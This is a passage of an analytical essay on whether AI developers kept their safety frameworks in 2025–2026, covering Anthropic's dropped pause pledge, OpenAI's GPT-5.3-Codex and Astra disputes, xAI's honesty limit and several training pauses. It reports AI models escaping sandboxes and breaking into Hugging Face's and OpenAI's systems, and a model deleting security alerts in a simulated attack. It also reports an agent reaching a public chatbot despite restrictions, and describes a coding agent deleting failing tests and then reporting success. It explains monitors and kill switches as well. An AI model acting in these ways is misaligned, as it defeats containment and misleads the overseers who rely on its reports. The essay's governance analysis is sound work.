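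The refusal also brought gains. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within a day or so of the ban, and some ChatGPT users publicly canceled their subscriptions after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. (OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, which critics doubted.) The gains may even have outweighed the losses. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, and the loss a company expects is a better measure of how much it will give up for a commitment than the final outcome.

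This is good evidence that Anthropic would take a serious risk to keep a promise. But the promise was about how customers may use a model, not about a capability threshold. No test result set off the dispute, and the Responsible Scaling Policy did not decide it. In the same week, Anthropic published the new version of that policy, which dropped the unilateral promise to pause, so a company can evidently keep one commitment while giving up another.

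Other developers could take from the affair the unhelpful lesson that a large enough customer can punish a supplier for its principles. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Their leaders may have changed their minds about national defense, but defense budgets gave them a strong incentive to do so.

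### Whether a broken commitment costs money

In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment, a few weeks after the Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation did not stop the deal, but it may have come too late to show whether investors would penalize the company, since they had probably agreed on most of the terms already. OpenAI also denied the accusation.

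Anthropic's valuation also rose after it dropped the promise to pause, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. This rise does not show that investors rewarded the change, because revenue grew even faster. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the May valuation at 20.5 times annualized revenue, and the same calculation for February gives about 27, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales than before. Dropping the promise also did not breach the policy, which allowed Anthropic to change it.

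*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, describes their rather negative first reaction to the loss of the pause commitment, then a more positive overall view because of the new risk reports and roadmap. An investor who relied on this analysis would have had no clear reason to sell.

The summer break-ins were a more serious failure, and customers had a direct interest in them. Yet according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which began with the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of its models in practical use, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. Customers seem to have chosen the better product. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models, so a buyer worried about containment would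 not obviously have been safer switching to it from OpenAI.

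## Commitments broken, reinterpreted or rewritten

Customers and investors did little in 2026 to punish developers that departed from their own frameworks. When a framework conflicted with a launch, the company was mostly free to choose what to do, so its explanation is useful evidence of how it regarded the rule. A company that feels bound by a rule will usually argue that it complied or admit that it didn't, while one that feels no obligation can stay silent or call the rule a mistake.

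### GPT-5.3-Codex and safeguards against misalignment

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level a model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards such a model needs, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff. A misaligned model, which acts against its developer's wishes, could switch off the monitoring meant to catch it if it were also good at hacking.

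OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company had not brought its safeguards against misalignment up to the framework's standard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card says the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It says OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

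The framework partly supports this reading. Its table includes the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but in the column that describes the danger. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not repeat the condition, so OpenAI had to carry it over.

Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists arguments the company could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, including that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI would then have to argue in a safeguards report that low autonomy meets the requirement. It instead treated low autonomy as a reason the requirement did not apply.

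That report would have been hard to write. In the model's system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also described the model's cyber results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one simulated attack, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, and used the key to delete the alerts. But it solved none of the challenges in a harder outside test of multistage attacks, and Apollo Research found that it seldom acted covertly. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but it had not shown this in the way its framework describes.

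OpenAI also lacked adequate safeguards to fall back on. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be enough for a safeguards report.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged breach of SB 53 "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, is better evidence because it was written ten months before the dispute. It described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards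 against misalignment. The commentary may have left out a condition for brevity, but it shows how at least one careful reader understood the text.

OpenAI defended its reading of the rule and never suggested that it could ignore its framework, much as American officials kept explaining why they needed land mines in South Korea. It disclosed the problem itself in a long technical document, including the weakness of its monitoring. But it noticed the ambiguity just as the stricter reading would have been burdensome, and it settled the question in its own favor without first changing the text. The Safety Advisory Group backed the judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

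OpenAI promised to be clearer in future versions of the framework. Six months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future work. By then, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The disputed safeguards might not have prevented the break-in, because they concerned large-scale use by staff. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing and close monitoring as part of internal deployment. The break-in probably did more to establish this practice than the framework's wording did.

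### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's dispute that month was about whether a model was new. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses extra computation on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

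The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and people had used a new frontier model for a week while Google cited evaluations of its predecessor.

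The benchmark scores alone don't prove that the underlying model had changed, since some of the gain could have come from the extra computation. But under the framework's wording, as Gallagher quotes it, a large enough improvement requires new tests whatever its cause, and a score that nearly triples is hard to call immaterial.

Google may still have kept its promise, since the quoted commitment is to evaluate and Google says it did. Whether it also had to publish the results at launch is a separate question, which had become more important since January because SB 53 required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Google's answers suggest that it accepted a duty to test but did not yet routinely explain its tests to outsiders. A company that routinely did so could have given the second answer first.

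### xAI's limit on lying

The numerical limit in xAI's framework, which concerned the honesty benchmark MASK, left much less room for argument. MASK uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. For example, a prompt might tell the model to act as a publicist for a company whose product the model believes is unsafe. The model fails if it contradicts its own belief.

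xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version that August. The August version ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This was a lenient limit, since a model that lied in nearly half of these situations would pass. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. MASK may indeed be a poor test of such a model, which is unlikely to work as a publicist. But honesty matters in coding too. A coding agent might delete the tests that its program fails and then report that every test passes. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on a user's behalf. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test, it could have written an exception into the framework it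 had just published, or chosen a better test of honesty for coding models.

The model must have been close to finished when xAI published the limit. Either the people who wrote the framework didn't know how the model was scoring, or they knew and didn't expect the limit to stop the release. Both possibilities suggest that the framework had little influence on the release.

xAI's wording elsewhere in the document was looser. METR quotes its description of the thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize". A lawyer could use that phrase to argue that the company never broke a promise, but this would also turn the limit into little more than a suggestion.

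A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is a rate of lying.) xAI may have worked to lower the rate, in which case the framework had some influence. It may also have trained the model to do well on this particular benchmark, or the result could be a coincidence. The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 was nominally about how the norm applied, but a limit does not in practice constrain a company that can invent an exception after seeing the score.

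### Companies as judges of their own rules

In each of these disputes, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. A builder who thinks the fire code doesn't require a second staircase has to persuade a building inspector before anyone moves in, but in early 2026, as Gallagher notes, no independent body could settle such a question for an AI developer before a model shipped.

OpenAI, Google and xAI all chose the reading of an unclear rule that let them release. These three cases can't show how often companies bend their rules, because the Midas Project looks for apparent violations and would hardly ever hear about an engineer who read an unclear sentence strictly and delayed a launch by a week. For the same reason, it would be misleading to calculate that three such readings in a row had only a one in eight chance if companies interpreted the rules fairly and half of the fair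 readings favored release. The companies' statements about the cases are still informative.

The critics Nolan and Gallagher name were watchdogs, a campaign group's lawyer, a blogger and a former employee, none of whom worked for a rival developer at the time. In July 2025, by contrast, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. A missing report may be easier to condemn than a sentence whose meaning is disputed. Researchers may also hesitate to accuse a competitor of creative interpretation if their own employer's framework contains equally vague sentences.

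### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic openly replaced that promise in version 3.0, which instead requires risk reports and a safety roadmap that describe the danger and explain what the company is doing about it.

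Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped design the original policy, justified the change by writing that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a model could help an amateur make a virus, and the evidence is mixed. If "yes" means the company may have to stop work for months while its rivals continue, everyone around the evaluator will hope for "no". Similarly, some pilots who could lose their license for reporting depression say nothing and keep flying, so the strict rule makes the airline less safe.

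This is a good argument for changing the policy, but not clearly for removing the pause. Anthropic could have kept the pause and asked an outside evaluator to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, which would have taken the decision away from those with the most to lose. Removing the pause also relieves the pressure on the evaluators, but by making their answer matter less. Karnofsky also did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments under the old policy, so by his account the pressure had not yet done any damage.

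Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If one careful developer stops and the others do not, a less careful company will build the dangerous model only a little later. But every developer can reason this way about the others. If each will stop only when the rest do, none will stop until someone arranges for them to stop together.

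Kaplan disputed the validity of the norm that a developer should stop when it can't make its model safe. Anthropic said that it could not make such a promise alone. It did not claim that its models were below the threshold or that people had misread the old policy. It still supported the broader norm of managing severe risks responsibly, but almost any published policy would satisfy that norm.

In July 2024, two outside writers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would discard policies of this kind "once they become inconvenient". They expected the pressure to come from investors and suppliers of computing power, who would not put billions of dollars into training runs that a safety policy could interrupt. Their prediction was right, but there is less evidence for their explanation. Kaplan spoke about competitors, and there is no public sign that investors asked for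 the change.

The reaction was critical but fairly mild. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but that summer it gave Anthropic's framework the best grade of any company's, higher than its previous grade. The new risk reports and roadmap may have made up for some of the loss in the panel's view, as they did for the researchers at GovAI. Anthropic had not restored the pledge by version 3.4.

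### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI had addressed the same problem in April 2025 by adding an exception to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

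The reasoning is that if anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain virus, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. But the second model could still add risk if it is much more popular or easier to use, because it would reach people who would never have looked for the first.

OpenAI wrote that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "to avoid a race to the bottom", but this condition could still allow large cuts. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 90, 70 and 30 out of 100 for strength (these scores are invented), and the first two developers both have a clause like OpenAI's. Each could cut its safeguards to 31 and still be more protective than the third. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the company that wants to make the cut assesses that risk itself.

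Other frameworks had similar exceptions. A footnote in Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so even the old promise to pause had an exception. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

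A norm can be strong despite a condition of this kind. Many states that joined the 1925 ban on poison gas reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. The great powers still refrained from using gas against one another in the Second World War, and many states later gave up their reservations. But OpenAI's condition is harder for outsiders to verify, because it depends on a comparison between safeguards that they can seldom inspect, whereas everybody would notice a gas attack.

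In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI did not use the exception, which would have required it to admit publicly that it was lowering its standard. It instead argued about what its own text meant, which suggests that it still wanted to be seen as meeting the standard.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". METR's comparison from the previous December listed eight companies with conditions for halting development: these four, Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of the weakening, including OpenAI's exception, predates that comparison, but the companies whose pledges were still intact were mostly not building the most capable models. A pause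 norm can achieve little if the leading developers don't follow it.

Leading developers said in 2026 that they might support a pause under certain conditions. The institute describes statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, made within days of each other, that endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support for a pause. But all of them wanted several well-resourced companies, in several countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and the proposals did not settle what would start or end a pause or who would decide. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Such statements are typical of a norm that is still spreading,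 because the companies argue for a common rule but will not yet follow it alone.

### Recognizing a rule without taking it for granted

The companies' explanations give some reason to hope that they take their frameworks seriously. All four gave reasons for their actions, and OpenAI, Google and xAI argued that they had not broken their frameworks. If the frameworks meant nothing to them, they could have said so or ignored the questions, and people seldom make excuses for breaking a rule they think nobody cares about.

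Legal risk could explain some of this. By 2026 SB 53 exposed OpenAI to fines, so its lawyers would have insisted that the company had complied, whatever its staff believed. Explanations that the law did not require are better evidence of internalized norms. xAI released its coding model before SB 53 became law and still offered a reason. Anthropic explained version 3.0 although SB 53 did not require it to. Both companies apparently thought they owed somebody an answer, although concern for their reputations could also explain this.

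The less hopeful reading is that pausing was never a secure norm at Anthropic, because people don't reconsider a rule they really take for granted. A hospital does not reconsider whether surgeons should wash their hands because a competitor has found that it can fit in more operations without it. If its managers met to discuss this, we would conclude that handwashing had never been secure there, however thoughtful the discussion was. Anthropic reconsidered pausing in much this way and decided against it.

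Finnemore and Sikkink's point about habit helps explain why the two readings fit different parts of the norm. By 2026 the leading developers had tested many models for dangerous capabilities and published many reports on the results. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it kept both practices and expanded the reporting. But hardly anyone at these companies had stopped work on a model because of a threshold, so pausing had no chance to become a habit. Version 3.0 is therefore better evidence that the industry had never internalized pausing than that it had internalized the practice and lost it.

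### Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, still requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework, and expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

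OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. But the framework's table uses the word "halt", and eleven days later some training and evaluation continued under stricter security, though many tasks involving Astra were on hold. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach beyond the current framework, but it had not yet released the framework update that was supposed to come before a Critical model.

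OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was Critical and that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. Until September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and another passage in the framework calls for sufficient safeguards during development without mentioning a halt. OpenAI had also specified and tested new safeguards before the release. But because it had set no Critical standard in advance, outsiders had nothing to compare those safeguards with. The company designed them for a model it wanted to release and then judged them good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes the company as still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thought every frontier training run should have.

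This was another dispute about how a commitment applied, though milder than xAI's. OpenAI announced the test result before it had to, agreed that the result called for action, and accepted real delays. But it interpreted "halt" as slowing down and strengthening the safeguards, which was a substantial response but less than its framework required.

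## Releases withheld and training paused

In 2025 and 2026, developers also held back models and stopped training, sometimes at a real loss to themselves. These sacrifices are the best evidence of whether developers have internalized the norm of following their frameworks. A sacrifice is most informative when the company lost something by it, its framework called for it, nobody had yet been harmed, and no government or newspaper would have forced the company to act anyway.

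### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its earlier models had run under Level 2, which involved training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 is meant to protect against more capable attackers, but not governments.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that monitor users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They target long, detailed help with making a weapon rather than single facts anyone can look up. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorize access. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.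 With hypothetical figures of two terabytes of weights and a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

These measures didn't stop the launch, though Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and block some harmless questions. The company had anticipated the expense and, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), started preparing while its best model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need the protections.

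Anthropic's framework may have required the decision, although the company presented it as voluntary. Anthropic said it had acted "proactively" because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed Level 3, and its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But by the company's own summary, the policy also required the higher standard "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4. It could have kept testing to try to rule out the danger, but if it wanted to release the model in May, its policy arguably left it no choice. That makes the case better evidence of internalization, because a company that follows a rule when the test results are unclear is treating the rule as binding.

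Nobody had reported any harm from the model, and no law required the decision. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out at the time that such plans were voluntary in the United States. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with their own models that year, so the caution was not limited to one company. The case is limited as evidence because a company willing to pay for a filter may still refuse to give up a product.

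### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but temporarily withheld it from public sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic gave access to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page model card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

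Customers would presumably have paid well for Mythos. WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* reports that it scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic gave the partners $100 million in usage credits, according to mythos.one, a website about the model.

But the public waited only about two months for a comparable model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which passed high-risk requests to an older model. Mythos Preview may also have been too expensive to sell widely in April. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, its price was $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1 in September. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, so this is only a possibility.

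Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably didn't require it to restrict Mythos. Since February, the policy had presented most safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic's own duties were mainly to report. The restriction is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was cautious, but weaker evidence that the policy made it cautious. The decision seems to have depended on something else, perhaps the judgment of a few leaders, and different leaders might decide differently.

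Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos before any known attack with the model, and no law required it to. It still faced some outside pressure, because it could have expected lawsuits if the model had helped criminals break into hospitals. The restriction was also excellent advertising to large companies, since it implied that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell. The publicity doesn't make the danger imaginary. Simon Willison, an independent software developer with no product to promote here, titled his response *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

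### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's restraint in the summer of 2026 came after its models had caused harm. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, published their own findings. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

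The incident exposed a gap in safety frameworks, which usually concentrate on what happens before a release. Most of their checks can miss a research model that will never reach a customer, and the model in this incident did its damage from inside a test.

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let tasks resume one at a time. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company was doing smaller runs to see how the models behaved.

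OpenAI did not quantify the "great cost" of all this. Astra came out less than four weeks after the company first warned about it, so the delay can't have been very long. The new monitoring may matter more because it is permanent. OpenAI estimated that it used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that commits that much computing power to monitoring every day for years is forming a habit, which a two-week pause is too short to create.

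The Preparedness Framework explains part of the pause, since OpenAI gave two reasons for it, Astra's possible Critical rating and the break-in. Without the break-in, the company is unlikely to have rebuilt its research systems so quickly. Hugging Face and the press knew about the break-in, and the EU's AI Office had just gained its enforcement powers. No authority is known to have ordered the pause, but OpenAI would have found it very awkward to continue as before.

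### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training without internet access found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the work after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The assumption about internet access had turned out to be false, so OpenAI no longer had grounds to continue. This is the clearest example from 2026 of a developer stopping work because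 a safety document no longer held.

OpenAI's public framework supports the same conclusion, though less directly. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and it could hardly claim to have met that requirement when it had just found a gap in its safeguards.

OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. At the time, however, it wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, a decision it announced on 25 September. Some models may therefore have been training for several of those days.

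ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, so the pause didn't directly reduce the company's sales. But OpenAI gave up the training run in which the agent had misbehaved and chose to start again with more safety measures, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

OpenAI was short of computing power that month, and stopping a training run can sometimes free chips to serve customers. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* and Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) both describe a company considering a slower pace, and Siddiqui adds that demand for Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. But freeing chips would be an odd reason to discard a run that had already used a lot of computing power.

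The September incident did no reported damage, so OpenAI paused training after a near miss. But the company was also under a lot of pressure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Lawmakers wanted AI companies to slow down, but President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". A federal order to stop was therefore unlikely, which makes the pause look more voluntary than that week's headlines might suggest.

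### Anthropic's search for its own break-ins

In response to the summer's events, Anthropic reviewed its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had escaped, according to 北京商报. Two of the affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

This is close to the kind of disclosure that would be hardest to explain without a norm, because the victims seemed unlikely to find out by themselves. But Anthropic did have reasons to look. OpenAI's break-in had shown what to look for, and an incident concealed in July would have been far more embarrassing if it had leaked in October, just as the company was selling shares.

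Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the setup of some training environments, and paused training it considered nonessential. The reassignment took substantial capacity away from product development. The pause is harder to assess because the company decided which training was essential.

### The rules OpenAI adopted

OpenAI described its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, two days after California's attorney general sued the company. The rules cover three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

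OpenAI applies its strictest rules to models still in research, before the public can use them. 日本時事新聞 lists the company's reasons. A model in research hasn't finished its safety training. Researchers sometimes use it on a scale that no customer would, as when they set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Training also involves an enormous number of actions that nobody checks one by one. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models keep trying to break out.

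A central system, the Control Room, can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This works even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it. If the Control Room fails, the models stop too. Railway brakes have long worked on the same principle, so a train stops if its air hose bursts.

This matters for internalization because the rule no longer depends entirely on someone remembering it a week before a launch. In September, staff took two and a half hours to stop the agent. Under the new system, work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet, and people would have to decide to restart it. Finnemore and Sikkink expected bureaucracies to sustain norms in roughly this way.

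Employees get access to the model next, and it can then use the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. Before taking this step, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it if it doesn't. Public release brings further tests, and outsiders examine the most capable models.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had already delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not yet ready to meet its own safety standards. It is less clear whether these rules reflect an internalized norm, because they were mostly a response to a public failure, OpenAI wrote them for itself, and they had been in operation for a few months at most. A good test would be whether the company still discards compromised training runs in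 two years, when the press is paying less attention.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged fit to sell and released on the 9th of that month.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under an order, and a company can comply with an order without believing in the reasons for it. The suspension is therefore almost no evidence of whether Anthropic had internalized a safety norm, however much money it lost. A voluntary withdrawal on the same day might have lost the company just as much, but it would have been much stronger evidence.

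After June, every developer knew that the US government was prepared to take a model off the market, so a company that paused in August or September might have been trying to avoid a similar order. Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Mythos came earlier, so they are slightly better evidence of internalized safety norms.

### Support for a slowdown

By September the leaders of three of the most advanced developers were talking about slowing down. Dario Amodei called for an "intentional global slowdown", and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, supported the call (Chen, 2026, *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call*). Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped that rivals would join it.

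All three companies supported a slowdown only if it was global, with others slowing down too. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's explanation was that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate each time AI reached a new threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the threshold should be and what would count as passing.

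Free Press Journal notes that an agreement among the labs could also run into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI nevertheless promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and to advocate international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

An executive risks little by supporting a slowdown that will begin only when the United States, China and every major competitor agree to it. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis may well have meant what they said, but a less sincere executive could safely have said the same, particularly while Trump was ruling out a slowdown.

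A few days later, OpenAI paused without waiting for anyone else. It stopped to repair a known gap and resumed once it was satisfied with the repair. Pausing for a repair did not commit the company to slower development, so it did not go further than its public position. No leading developer had yet slowed down alone for a long period because its models were becoming more capable than its safeguards could handle.

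### The restraint that outsiders hear about

All of these cases are public because a company or a government made them so, which probably gives a misleading picture of how often developers hold back. Suppose that developers face twenty close decisions in a year, and are careful in ten and careless in ten. They announce eight of the careful decisions, and outsiders discover two of the careless ones. The public record would then show developers being careful four times out of five, when the truth was half. (The numbers are invented, but companies do have better reasons to publicize their caution than their carelessness.)

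Public evidence can also understate restraint. Developers don't usually announce that an evaluator persuaded a team to spend three more weeks on a filter. If developers had fully internalized the norm, most restraint would look like this, and outsiders would hardly ever hear of it. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this kind of restraint, since OpenAI mentioned it as one example of its standards at work. But the mention was brief and gives outsiders little way to check how long the release was delayed or whether the model had other problems.

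OpenAI's disclosure rules may help a little. Any employee can propose making an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. But that group is inside the company, and the rules concern failures, so they would not reveal launches that went ahead despite someone's doubts.

The known cases also come from just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have held models back without announcing it, or may never have needed to. Until there is evidence either way, the record supports conclusions only about Anthropic and OpenAI, even if read generously.

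| Case | What it cost | Did the framework require it? | Before or after harm? | Would something else have forced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Extra computing, security work and some wrongly blocked questions | Arguably yes, though Anthropic presented it as a precaution | Before | No |
| Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, April 2026 | About two months of wider sales, offset by publicity | Probably not | Before | Not by law, though fear of lawsuits may have contributed |
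| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, announced August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, a large run on hold, and lasting monitoring costs | Partly, because of Astra's possible Critical rating | After the Hugging Face break-in | Probably, at least in part |
| OpenAI's pause of its most capable models, September 2026 | Up to eleven days of work and a discarded training run | Arguably yes, and its safety case no longer held | After a near miss | Possibly, given the publicity, but a federal order was unlikely |
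| Anthropic's reassignment of staff and partial training pause, summer 2026 | About 150 engineers' product work and some training | Unclear | After its own models' break-ins | Possibly |
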